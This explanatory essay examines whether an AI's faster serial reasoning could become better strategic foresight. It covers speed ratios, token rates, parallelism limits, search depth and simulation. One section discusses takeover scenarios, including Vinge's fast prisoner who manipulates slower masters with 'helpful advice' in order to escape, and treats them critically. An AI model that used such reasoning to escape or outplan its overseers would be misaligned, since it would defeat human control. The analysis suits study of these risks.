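# Converting faster thinking into foresight: how to judge what an AI's speed advantage is worth

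## The claim that faster thinking can become better foresight

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a fast enough machine could turn its speed into foresight, the ability to anticipate the consequences of one's own and others' actions well enough to choose better now. In a contest between people, firms or armies, speed and foresight usually count as rival ways to win. One side acts and corrects itself after seeing the result, before the other has answered, while the slower side works out where its moves lead before making them. These writers argue that a machine that reasons many times faster than its human opponents would not have to choose, because it could spend the time between their decisions deliberating, running through possible futures and revising its plans, and still answer first.

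John Boyd, a US Air Force pilot who became a theorist of war, made a well-known military case for speed. He described every decision-maker as repeating a cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, known as the "OODA loop". In the briefing *Patterns of Conflict*, part of his *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, he argued that the side with the faster tempo gets inside its adversary's cycle, so the adversary keeps forming a picture of a situation that has already changed and becomes confused. INFORMS, a society for operations research, noted in *OODA Loop* (2010) that people often reduce this argument to the rule that the shorter loop always wins. That rule leaves out the fact that orientation is itself thinking, and a side can shorten its loop by doing less of it.

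Human planners have to choose between thinking longer and acting sooner. A general who spends three more days on a plan gives the enemy three more days to move. An AI that reasons 50 times faster than a good human planner needs only about 20 hours for a plan that would take the planner six weeks of unbroken work. If the enemy needs a week to act, the AI can finish that plan and still act first. It faces the general's choice only when a plan needs more thought than it can fit in before the enemy's next action.

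A weather forecast is worthless if it takes longer to compute than the weather takes to arrive, however good the model. Sandberg (2018) uses forecasts that once would have taken years and now take hours as an example of speed making something possible in the time available. He lists making one event happen before another as a separate benefit, as when a doctor treats a condition before it becomes serious. Quick reaction mostly provides this second benefit. For faster thinking to become better foresight, the extra thinking must produce something that the thinker could not otherwise have had in time.

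A quick answer can also come from slow work done earlier. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large shop. An employee can respond as fast as any individual would, because the company spent months or years setting up the procedures and incentives that put the employee there. In AI 2027, a forecast in story form from April 2025, human researchers at a fictional AI company propose ideas, and the AIs immediately reply with a report showing that they tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising.

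### The thinking budget

How much thinking fits between an opponent's moves depends on two quantities. The first is the *speed ratio*, written *r*: how many times faster the system completes a given piece of reasoning than a skilled human does, at equal quality. It rests on *serial speed*, meaning how fast the system completes a chain of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the one before. The other quantity is the *move interval*, the wall-clock time between one consequential action by the opponent and the next. Their product is the *thinking budget*, the human-equivalent thinking time available between the opponent's moves:

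thinking budget = *r* × move interval

In AI 2027, copies of the most advanced research system run at about 50 times human thinking speed in September 2027. If a rival firm makes its important decisions at a weekly meeting, each copy can do 50 × 1 week, or 50 weeks, of human-equivalent thinking between meetings. The scenario uses the same arithmetic when it has a year pass every week inside the AI workforce. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of its authors, apply this arithmetic to a later system that averages 200 times human speed and so fits about 100 years of thinking into half a year.

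Those 50 weeks include no sleep or weekends. They come to 8,400 hours, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year more than four years, so the 50-week figure, if anything, understates the time available for thinking. It also covers only a single chain of thought. The AI 2027 system runs as 300,000 copies, and if each counts as one researcher, they do about 290,000 person-years of work in a week. Running more copies raises *throughput*, the amount of reasoning done per second across all copies, but the longest chain is still 50 weeks, so the extra copies don't help a planner who must finish each step before starting the next.

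The opponent sets the move interval, and people who quote large speed ratios tend to leave it out. Against a security analyst who responds to an alarm within ten minutes, the same system has 8 hours and 20 minutes of thought, roughly a working day. Its speed is unchanged, but it has less time to think because the analyst acts sooner. Real opponents, such as armies and companies, observe, plan and act continuously rather than in turns, and they make decisions at irregular moments, so any single figure for the interval is an approximation.

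### What the proponents claim

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave an early version of the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, and selection has to try everything out in the world itself. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. In this theory, speed becomes foresight because the fast thinker tries out actions on a model and makes its mistakes there rather than in the world.

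Bostrom introduced the standard terms for this idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *speed superintelligence* can do what a human mind does, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A *quality superintelligence* can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, though it may be no faster at the tasks humans can do. Extra speed can help more than extra people, for example in looking up a fact. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a person working at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one.

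Bostrom's example of a fast mind is an emulation of a human brain on fast hardware. In the passage that Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation running at 10,000 times biological speed writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. To the slower of these two minds, a friend's falling teacup would take several hours to reach the carpet, long enough to order a replacement and read a couple of papers, though the delivery would still take as long as usual. For a one-metre drop, the fall would actually seem to last about an hour and a quarter.

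Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Their article *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, says that physics permits minds tens of thousands of times faster than ours, if not millions or billions. They get the lower figure by comparing transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with the fastest neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. The ratio is at least ten million. Allowing a generous thousand sequential transistor operations for the work of each neural spike still leaves a factor of 10,000. They say they are not predicting what a full simulation of a neuron would take. The figure concerns what is physically possible, and the speed of a particular AI system on particular hardware has to be measured separately.

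Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes the point by showing people video of a crowd slowed by a factor of up to a hundred or so, in which almost nobody seems to move. He then asks them to imagine digital minds 10 million times faster than humans, to which we would look about as active as plants. Ten million is again a ratio between the speeds of components, and faster switches do not speed up reasoning by the same factor. But humans would still seem slow to a mind with a much smaller advantage. While a person takes a minute to answer a question, an AI that thinks a hundred times faster would have the equivalent of an hour and forty minutes to prepare for the answer.

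Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a more restrained claim about AI's speed advantage. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman. He supposes that AI can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, yet has this country take only ten cognitive actions for each one of ours.

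The budgets that follow from these claims differ enormously:

| Speed ratio | Opponent acts every 10 minutes | Every day | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (Amodei) | 1 hour 40 minutes | 10 days | 10 weeks |
| 50 (AI 2027) | 8 hours 20 minutes | 50 days | 50 weeks |
| 10,000 (Yudkowsky and Soares) | 69 days | 27 years | 192 years |

The AI's thinking time increases a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, and by almost exactly the same factor when its opponent acts every week instead of every ten minutes. A modestly fast AI facing a slow committee can therefore have as much time to think as an AI on exotic hardware facing a quicker opponent.

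### Why takeover scenarios depend on it

Much of the interest in the claim comes from scenarios in which an AI gains power against the wishes of the people running it. Such an AI would start with few of the assets that usually decide conflicts, so the scenarios depend heavily on its ability to plan. Vinge's example is a prisoner locked in a house who can communicate with the outside only through masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The prisoner needs only time to work out how the masters will react, not strength or great genius.

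Yudkowsky and Soares list strategic planning, along with science and technology, among the modest advantages that have repeatedly let one group of humans dominate another, citing the Spanish conquistadors as an example. In one ending of AI 2027, a later system is by far the best strategist the United States has in every wargame and simulation. Amodei asks readers to imagine being a national security adviser who has to respond to the "country of geniuses". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Amodei warned this country might be the most serious national security threat in a century.

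These examples are not evidence that faster thinking produces better foresight. The prisoner is a thought experiment, the wargames are part of a story, and the conquistadors had many advantages besides time to think. The scenarios depend heavily on how much extra thinking time improves plans against human opponents. If it makes them much better, a fast AI could be dangerous without being any wiser than a capable person. If it makes them only slightly better, the scenarios are plausible only if the AI has some other advantage.

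### Faster is not the same as better

Vinge also raised the first objection. He doubted that a dog's mind, sped up enormously and given a thousand years of experience, would arrive at a single human insight. He called a mind that is merely faster "weak superhumanity" and held that strong superhumanity would need more than speed. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence wrongly took the weak form as its model.

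The speed ratio compares two thinkers *at equal quality*, so it can vary by task and may not exist for some tasks. A dog has no speed ratio for writing contracts because it can never write one. Similarly, a system can have a ratio of 100 on routine code and no meaningful ratio on judging whether a foreign ministry is bluffing. A single number for how fast a system thinks hides this difference, as do forecasts in which every ability improves together. Amodei's 50 million AIs are both faster and more capable than any Nobel laureate. In AI 2027, a single copy running at human speed is already better at AI research than any person. These may be reasonable forecasts, but an AI like that could win through its quality, so we would learn little from its victory about what its speed was worth.

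The scenario's own figures show that a large gain in speed can produce a much smaller gain in results. Some months earlier in the story, the company has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up 30 times, but algorithmic progress is only four times faster. The scenario attributes this to bottlenecks and to diminishing returns from coding labour.

Bostrom has a reply to the dog example. He grants that the three forms of superintelligence differ in *direct reach*, the tasks each is good at as it stands, but argues that they have the same *indirect reach* because each could in time build the others. A fast mind of human quality could spend subjective centuries designing a better mind. This is a serious answer for a system that can already do AI research, but it doesn't apply to the dog. It also changes the claim, because the fast mind now succeeds by becoming a different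 mind, which takes computing power and experiments as well as thought.

The reading group's discussion, *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, offers a more abstract reply. A human can carry out the steps of any computation, very slowly, so perhaps a quality superintelligence is just one that carries them out radically faster. That may be true in principle, but the time required makes it hopeless in practice. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the human brain performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At one operation a second, a person would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of such a mind's thought by hand. A person sped up 10,000 times would still need more than 3,000 years, and would have to know which computation to perform.

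Extra thinking time helps when a competent thinker would otherwise fail for lack of time, for example by not finishing a contract or not considering a rival's obvious counter-move. People often lose contests this way, so the gain could be large. Extra time helps much less when the thinker lacks a concept or a fact. An AI that does a year's worth of thinking between two board meetings will not learn from it what the rival's directors said to each other in private.

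Judging such a claim therefore requires answering several questions in order. How much faster does the system think on this kind of task, at equal quality? How long does the opponent leave between moves, and how does the system use that time to improve its plan? How much does each additional hour of thinking add? Does the situation stay the same while the system thinks, or must the plan wait for observations, experiments and physical work? How far ahead can anyone predict the events in question? Are the opponents hard to predict, or do they have fast AI of their own?

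## How much faster the system really thinks

The ten-million-to-one ratio between transistor and neuron speeds doesn't account for how many clock ticks or neuron firings a useful thought takes. The AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024) counted the ticks for a language model in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* and arrived at a far smaller ratio.

### Erdil's calculation

A language model writes in *tokens*, chunks of text about the size of a short word. It produces each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers. In each layer, the processor multiplies those numbers by large tables of *weights*, the values set during training. The layers have to run in order because each one works on the output of the one before it.

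Erdil took the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) made by Nvidia, which ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and from the next one 200 to 350. With these and other delays, the chip needs about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication at all. One large enough to keep most of its circuits busy takes at least 100 microseconds or so. A typical large model had about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in sequence in each, which gives:

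200 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second

Those 20 milliseconds contain about 28 million clock ticks. In the same time, a neuron firing a hundred times a second fires twice. A commenter on Erdil's post correctly objected that a single firing isn't a useful piece of thinking either, which is another reason not to compare the two rates.

Erdil went further and denied that the models of 2024 thought faster than humans in any meaningful sense. He estimated that the brain can do the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A model needed 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations to produce one token, so hardware with a brain's capacity could run it at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. This argument compares amounts of computation, but an opponent cares about when the answer arrives. In the comments on his post, Erdil accepted that a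 model producing 50 tokens a second writes around 20 words a second, while a person typing quickly manages perhaps one. He didn't count this as faster thinking, because by that standard a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. Another commenter suggested comparing times on the harder tasks that both models and people can do, and estimated that models are 10 to 100 times faster on those.

### How fast the systems of 2026 write

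A commenter who works on AI hardware replied that Erdil's limit applied only to general-purpose chips. He imagined a machine with a separate multiplying circuit for each of a model's 175 billion weights. It would need about 310,000 times as many such circuits as Nvidia's H100 chip has, and he thought it could run about a million times faster than a brain. He also thought nobody would build it, because slower machines shared by many users earn far more from the same silicon.

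Using a smaller model is a cheaper way to save time. It has fewer or narrower layers, so each token takes less computation, but its output is usually worse. Erdil's example was GPT-3.5, which generated text faster than GPT-4.

In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern (2025) listed ten ways to make language models respond faster. His starting point was a demonstration in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, running at 1,500 tokens a second, finished a task in 1.5 seconds. Some of his methods speed up the hardware, for example by raising clock rates with stronger cooling or permanently wiring one model's weights into a chip. Others reduce the work per token by merging layers or pruning the network. Several shorten the text, through terser reasoning or programming languages designed for models to write. He guessed that all of them together might bring the 1.5 seconds down to about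 10 milliseconds, a factor of 150, but nobody had built such a system. Pruning a model that heavily would also make its answers worse, which he hoped to offset by running ten copies and picking the best answer.

Measured speeds have already passed Erdil's figure. Edwards's *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips* (2026) gives the speed of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in ordinary service, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives that of a large Chinese model. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* reports a median speed over live customer traffic. The fastest systems run on chips from Cerebras, which makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer. OpenAI reports speeds for these systems in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) and *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) gives the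 speed of a trillion-parameter model that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis timed independently.

| System | Date | Tokens per second | Time per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil's estimate | 2024 | 50 | 20 ms | Calculation |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | February 2026 | 68 | 15 ms | Edwards |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | August 2026 | 78 | 13 ms | *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* |
| GPT-6 Astra, Fast mode | September 2026 | 84 | 12 ms | Median on live traffic, Vercel |
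| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | August 2026 | up to 750 | 1.3 ms | Developer's maximum, OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | May 2026 | 981 | 1.0 ms | Independent test, VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model | February 2026 | over 1,000 | under 1 ms | Developer's figure, OpenAI |

Ordinary service still runs at close to 50 tokens a second. OpenAI describes Ultrafast as up to 14 times faster than its standard service, which implies about 54 tokens a second for standard GPT-5.6 Sol. Erdil's estimate therefore still roughly matches how fast companies usually run large models, but it was wrong as an upper limit.

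His figure of 100 microseconds assumed that the operator wants to keep the chip busy. GPUs are most efficient when they process many users' requests together, but each user then waits longer for a token. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* describes this trade-off between total output and speed for each user. An operator can give up some total output and charge more for the speed. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, runs up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode* documentation.

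The hardware has changed too. A GPU keeps the model's weights in separate memory chips and has to fetch them repeatedly to generate text. Cerebras (2026) explains that its wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory right beside 900,000 processing cores. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit on one wafer, so the company splits its layers across wafers, and only the intermediate results travel between them. OpenAI has not published how many multiplications the model must do in sequence per token, but if the number is 200, each one takes less than 7 microseconds at 750 tokens a second. Cerebras had earlier reported 969 tokens a second for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, with its weights at full 16-bit precision, so the gain doesn't depend on using a small model.

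Erdil also assumed one full pass through the model for each token. With *speculative decoding*, a module that needs little compute predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. DeepSeek V4 Pro comes with an optional module of this kind.

The order of the layers still matters as much as it did in 2024. Spreading one answer over more GPUs helps only up to a point, because the chips have to synchronise after every layer. Cerebras, which competes with GPU makers, says that adding chips beyond this point slows the answer down. GPUs have improved, though. Harris (2026), who works for Nvidia, reports in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs run the newer GPT-6 Astra up to eight times faster than its standard mode, but he gives no rate in tokens per second.

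### Why tokens per second is not the speed ratio

Models need different numbers of tokens to solve the same problem. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the model is competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills, while writing about a third as many tokens. If both models wrote at the same speed, GPT‑5.6 Sol would finish in about a third of the time. Across a set of benchmarks, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that the model used 42 million output tokens, compared with a median of 62 million for comparable models.

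A quicker answer may also be worse. In an internal test by GitLab, a software company, GPT-6 Astra finished a typical coding run 43.4% faster than GPT-5.6 Sol and used 42.7% fewer tokens, but it solved 63.3% of the tasks, compared with Sol's 76.7%. If "43.4% faster" means 43.4% less time, Astra was about 1.8 times as fast per run but only about 1.5 times as fast per solved task. Even the lower figure is generous, since it assumes that someone notices every failure without time or effort and that a failed task might work on another try. OpenAI's Codex-Spark saves time partly by doing less. By default, it makes small edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks.

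A system also spends time on things other than writing. OpenAI estimated how long its coding models take with this sum:

task time = output tokens ÷ writing speed + input tokens ÷ reading speed + tool time + network delay

Faster writing shortens only the part of a task spent writing. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol in standard and Ultrafast mode on tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as legal briefs and financial models. In Ultrafast mode, the model wrote up to 14 times faster but finished the tasks only 5.6 times faster at matched quality. If it wrote 14 times faster throughout, writing took about 88% of the original time and everything else about 12%. Even a model that wrote instantly would then finish less than nine times faster than the standard one.

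Comparisons between different models show the same loss. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, says that GPT-5.6 Sol in this mode writes 11 times faster than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It finished the 2,500 expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam only seven times faster, in 11 hours 11 minutes against 78 hours 27 minutes, with what Er calls comparable accuracy. Both sets of results come from the company that sells the chips. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* (2026) points out that 750 tokens a second and the factor of 14 are maximums, and that OpenAI did not say how many requests reach them.

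For very short tasks, the delay before the first token matters more than the writing speed. *Ultra Instinct*, a 2025 essay by a robotics developer, puts this delay at about half a second for a modern model and notes that people in conversation react several times faster. Vercel reports a median delay of 1.1 seconds for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode. A system like this can write a long report many times faster than a person and still be slower to catch a falling cup.

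### Timing matched tasks

The speed ratio should come from timing people and the system on the same tasks. The tasks should resemble the planning in question, and graders who don't know which answers came from the system should set a standard that both must meet. Each time should run from when the task arrives until there is an acceptable result, including failed attempts and checking. METR's "time horizon" can't replace this test, because it measures how long people would take on the tasks a model can complete, not how long the model takes.

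Suppose a skilled analyst needs four hours, including any rework, to turn logs into a sound account of a break-in. For each attempt, the system writes 60,000 tokens and spends 2.5 minutes on reading, tools and network delays. Checking each attempt automatically takes two more minutes, and three in four attempts pass. If the attempts are independent, the system needs an average of 1⅓ attempts to pass.

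| | Standard, 54 tokens per second | Ultrafast, 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 18.5 min | 1.3 min |
| Reading, tools and network | 2.5 min | 2.5 min |
| Automatic check | 2 min | 2 min |
| One attempt | 23 min | 5.8 min |
| Average time to an accepted result | 30.7 min | 7.8 min |
| Speed ratio (240 min ÷ average time) | 7.8 | 31 |

The model writes 14 times faster in the second column, but the speed ratio rises only fourfold. If the model wrote instantly, the ratio would be 40. If a person had to spend 15 minutes reviewing each attempt in place of the automatic check, the ratio would drop to 5 in the first column and just under 10 in the second. Apart from the two writing speeds, these inputs are made up, so anyone using the method would need to replace them with measurements. The vendors' tests described here didn't time human experts, so they don't give a speed ratio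 in this sense.

The speed ratio also depends on the standard of work required. Erdil's example is chess in 1997, when a program on a home computer could match the best players only if it had orders of magnitude more time than they had. Its speed ratio against a grandmaster was far below one, though it could beat most amateurs in moments. For work like strategic planning, a ratio measured on easy tasks probably overstates the advantage on hard ones.

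### What more copies can and cannot speed up

Erdil recommended comparing AIs with humans by throughput, the total operations each side performs per second. Throughput is a sensible measure of how much work AI does in the world, but it's a poor guide to how soon a particular plan will be ready, because some tasks don't go faster with more workers.

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, Sandberg explains the difference with two calculations. To add up 1,024 numbers, one processor needs 1,023 additions in a row. Enough processors working at the same time can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and reach the total after ten rounds. But when calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another, a second processor can't start on the later part of the motion until the first has worked out the earlier part, because each position depends on the positions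 just before it.

A computation's *critical path* is its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If the computation takes *T* steps in total and its critical path is *C* steps long, using more processors can speed it up by a factor of at most *T* ÷ *C*. This limit is about 102 for the 1,024 numbers and close to one for the three bodies.

When planning, copies of the system can search different documents, estimate the costs of different options, or test one plan against different enemy responses at the same time. But they can't divide up a line of argument in which each conclusion determines what to examine next. Someone also has to combine the findings, and if a copy discovers a flaw in the plan, the work that relied on the flawed part has to be redone.

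Suppose a plan needs 100 hours of human-equivalent reasoning, 10 of which must be done in sequence. A hundred copies working at human speed finish it in 10.9 hours, if passing results between them takes no time, and a million copies still need 10 hours. If each of the hundred copies has a speed ratio of 50, the plan takes about 13 minutes. Doubling the speed of each copy would then halve the time, but doubling the number of copies would save only about half a minute.

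Extra copies can sometimes shorten a wait by working on guesses. Gwern suggests that while a system waits for a user's answer, it could plan for each likely answer and have a response ready when the real one comes. This works much better with three likely answers than with three thousand, and the system still has to work through the whole chain of steps for any answer it didn't guess.

An operator also has to trade speed against the number of copies, because making each copy faster usually reduces the total output from the same chips. AI 2027 forecasts 300,000 copies of an AI running at a speed ratio of 50, which would require enough hardware to run them all at that speed at once.

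### The limit set by the speed of light

Sandberg estimates that today's processors switch about five orders of magnitude more slowly than ordinary matter allows, so hardware could still become much faster. But a fast computer also has to be small if its parts are to signal each other within one cycle. In a cycle of length *t*, a signal can travel at most *c* × *t*, where *c* is the speed of light. That is about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 300 nanometres in a femtosecond, which is a millionth of a nanosecond. If the signal has to return within the same cycle, the parts can be only half as far apart.

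Erdil used this limit to argue against the proposal to give every weight its own circuit. A single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> such circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The commenter replied that engineers would use thousands of small chips connected by optical links, each with its own fast clock. This would let the individual chips run fast, but a token would still have to pass through all the layers in order, so the travel time between chips would add to the time each token takes.

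The time signals take to cross the machine hardly matters for current systems. Suppose a model fills a machine ten metres across, and each token requires 200 crossings. The signals then travel two kilometres per token, which takes about 10 microseconds in optical fibre, where light moves at roughly 70% of its speed in a vacuum. This delay alone would limit the machine to about 100,000 tokens a second, far above the fastest rates of 2026. A speed ratio of 50 or 100 is well within that limit, but a ratio of a million probably requires a much more compact machine.

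Distance matters sooner for copies that have to confer. A message through fibre takes about 0.2 seconds to reach the far side of the Earth and return. That is like a ten-second wait for a mind with a speed ratio of 50, and like a wait of more than half an hour for one with a ratio of 10,000.

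## How the time between an opponent's moves becomes a better plan

A system with a large thinking budget can use it to look more moves ahead, simulate more outcomes, prepare its replies or practise on a model of the situation. Some of these uses gain much more from extra speed than others.

Suppose a ferry company shares a route with one rival, whose managers meet every Monday to set their fares. Before the next meeting, the company has to publish its fares for the season, and it can hold them or cut them. Compared with holding fares, cutting them earns the company £60,000 more over the season if the rival does nothing, and £40,000 less if the rival matches the cut.

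### Looking more moves ahead

A planner that considers only its own next move will cut the fares, expecting to gain £60,000, but one that also considers the rival's most damaging reply will leave them unchanged. *Planning depth* is the number of successive moves and replies a planner considers, and increasing it from one to two reverses the decision here.

Each extra move multiplies the work. With *b* options at every move, a search to depth *d* has to examine about *b<sup>d</sup>* positions. A system that does *r* times as much computation in the same time can look Δ*d* moves further, where:

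*b*<sup>*d* + Δ*d*</sup> = *r* × *b<sup>d</sup>*, so Δ*d* = ln *r* ÷ ln *b*

| Options per move (*b*) | Extra moves at *r* = 10 | *r* = 100 | *r* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (chess, every legal move) | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 5.9 (chess, ideal pruning) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A hundredfold speed advantage therefore lets an exhaustive search look only about 1.3 moves further ahead, counting each side's move separately. A 10,000-fold advantage adds only about 2.6 moves, because the added depth grows with the logarithm of the speed advantage.

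Reducing the number of options helps far more. Chess programs stop examining a move as soon as they find a reply that makes it worse than a move they already have, because nothing else about that move could change their choice. If a program always examines the best moves first, this pruning reduces the work to about the square root of *b<sup>d</sup>*, as if each position had 5.9 options instead of 35. The program still chooses the same move as an exhaustive search would. With enough time to examine a million positions, it can look about eight moves ahead instead of four. To gain those four moves through speed alone, it would have to run a million times faster. If it examines the worst moves first, though, pruning doesn't reduce the work at all.

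DeepMind's program AlphaZero went further and used a neural network to choose which moves to examine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes its match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, with a minute for each move. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, yet AlphaZero won without losing a game. It clearly got more out of each position it examined, but it may not have done less computation overall, because a neural network needs much more computation to assess a position than Stockfish's hand-written rules did.

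Stockfish's developers later made a similar trade. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) compares several versions on a position from one of AlphaZero's games in which AlphaZero was a pawn down but had enough compensation. Two older versions examined about 7.5 million positions a second and rated AlphaZero's opponent slightly ahead. Version 12, which used a neural network to assess positions, examined only 4.6 million a second. Both it and version 14 rated the position equal. One position is little evidence of playing strength, but it shows how a program can examine fewer positions a second and assess them better.

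A selective planner can also overlook the right move. *Chess AI* (2021) tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed problem in which White can win. The program at first rated Black nearly three pawns ahead. It was slow to find the key move because its rules for spotting promising moves made it search that line less deeply than others. Similarly, if the ferry company dismissed the idea that its rival would match the cut, it could search far ahead very quickly and still choose wrongly.

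Outside games, nobody supplies a list of legal moves. The ferry company could also change its timetable, advertise or offer to buy its rival. The value of *b* depends on which options the planner thinks of, so a claim that an AI can plan twenty moves ahead means little unless we know which options it left out.

### Simulating what might happen

The search assumed that the rival would choose the reply that hurts most. Real managers may be distracted or short of cash, so the company might do better to weigh each reply by its probability. If its model gives the rival a 40% chance of matching, the expected gain from cutting is:

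0.6 × £60,000 − 0.4 × £40,000 = £20,000

On these figures the company should cut after all. The sum is easy because it includes only one uncertainty. In practice bookings also depend on the weather, fuel prices and much else, and a planner can handle these with *rollouts*. Each rollout is one simulated continuation of events from the present situation, here a whole season. Suppose the gain from cutting varies between simulated seasons with a standard deviation of £100,000. The average of *n* independent rollouts then has a standard error, its typical distance from the model's true average, of:

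standard error = £100,000 ÷ √*n*

Suppose also that an analyst needs 100 minutes to work through one season, and a system with a speed ratio of 100 needs one minute. Working without a break from one Monday to the next, the analyst can finish about 100 rollouts and the system about 10,000. Having a hundred times as many rollouts makes the estimate ten times as precise, reducing the standard error from £10,000 to £1,000. Because no rollout depends on another, copies of the system can run them in parallel, so throughput helps here as much as serial speed.

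The square root also appears in Hoeffding's inequality, a more cautious bound that doesn't depend on how the outcomes are distributed. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) uses it for outcomes scored between 0 and 1. After *n* rollouts, the chance that the true average exceeds the simulated one by more than √(ln(1/δ) ÷ (2*n*)) is at most δ. If δ is 5%, that margin is about 0.12 after 100 rollouts and 0.012 after 10,000.

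More rollouts don't correct errors in the model. If the rival would really match the cut 70% of the time, cutting loses an average of £10,000. The system would still estimate a gain of £20,000, give or take £1,000, because every rollout uses the same wrong probability. Cutting makes money on average only if the chance of a match is below 60%, and the company can't learn that chance by simulating more seasons.

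### Preparing replies in advance

Chess programs also think during the opponent's turn, which programmers call *pondering*. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a program can assume that the opponent will play the reply it expects and start working on its answer. If the guess is right, the program can answer at once or use the time it has saved to keep searching. Martin Sedlak explains in *Pondering confusion*, a discussion among chess programmers, that the program answers at once if the opponent has already thought for longer than the program would have. If the guess is wrong, the program takes back the guessed move and starts again. The wiki cites the programmer Robert Hyatt's estimate that about half of these guesses are right.

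A program that predicts half of its opponent's moves correctly can still waste most of the thinking it does while waiting. One programmer in the discussion *Pondering?* suspected that opponents think longest when they are changing their minds, which is when they are least likely to play the expected move. If an opponent plays the expected move after one minute and an unexpected one after nine, 90% of the program's thinking during those ten minutes is wasted. He based this argument on how programs search and gave no measurements.

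A program can instead search all the opponent's replies and store the results, some of which will be useful whatever the opponent plays. Another programmer objected in *Pondering?* that this either loses a move of depth or saves no time. Pondering seems to help overall. A hobbyist's test, SCCT's *deep brain rating*, compared copies of one chess engine with pondering on and off. Pondering added about 65 rating points on one processor and 101 on four. A 65-point lead means scoring about 59% against the weaker version.

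In a game between two similar programs, pondering can roughly double each side's thinking time. But when a system with a speed ratio of 50 faces a rival that meets weekly, almost the whole week is the rival's time. The system often won't need to guess what the rival will do, because it can wait until the rival announces its fares and still do 50 weeks' worth of thinking before the next meeting. Guessing ahead matters if the company must reply within minutes, perhaps because passengers are already comparing fares, or if its reply takes preparation, such as hiring another crew.

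The company could also write a plan with one response if the rival matches, another if it holds and another if it cuts further. With three possible replies at each of four weekly meetings, there are 81 sequences, and dividing 50 weeks of thinking equally allows about four days for each. With ten possible replies at each meeting, there are 10,000 sequences and about 50 minutes for each. A sensible planner would give the likely sequences more time and combine those that lead to the same situation.

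### Practising between real moves

A rule that gives an action for every situation covers all the branches without listing them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls such a rule a *policy* and describes it as a plan that depends entirely on the current input. Around 1990 he designed Dyna, a family of systems that improve their policies between real actions by practising on a learned model.

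Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, explains how Dyna works. The system takes a real action and records what happened in its model. It then picks a situation and an action, looks up what the model predicts and learns from the prediction as if it had really happened. The version called Dyna-Q stores an estimate *Q* of how good each action is in each situation, and corrects it after every real or simulated step:

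new *Q* = old *Q* + β × (reward + γ × value of the next situation − old *Q*)

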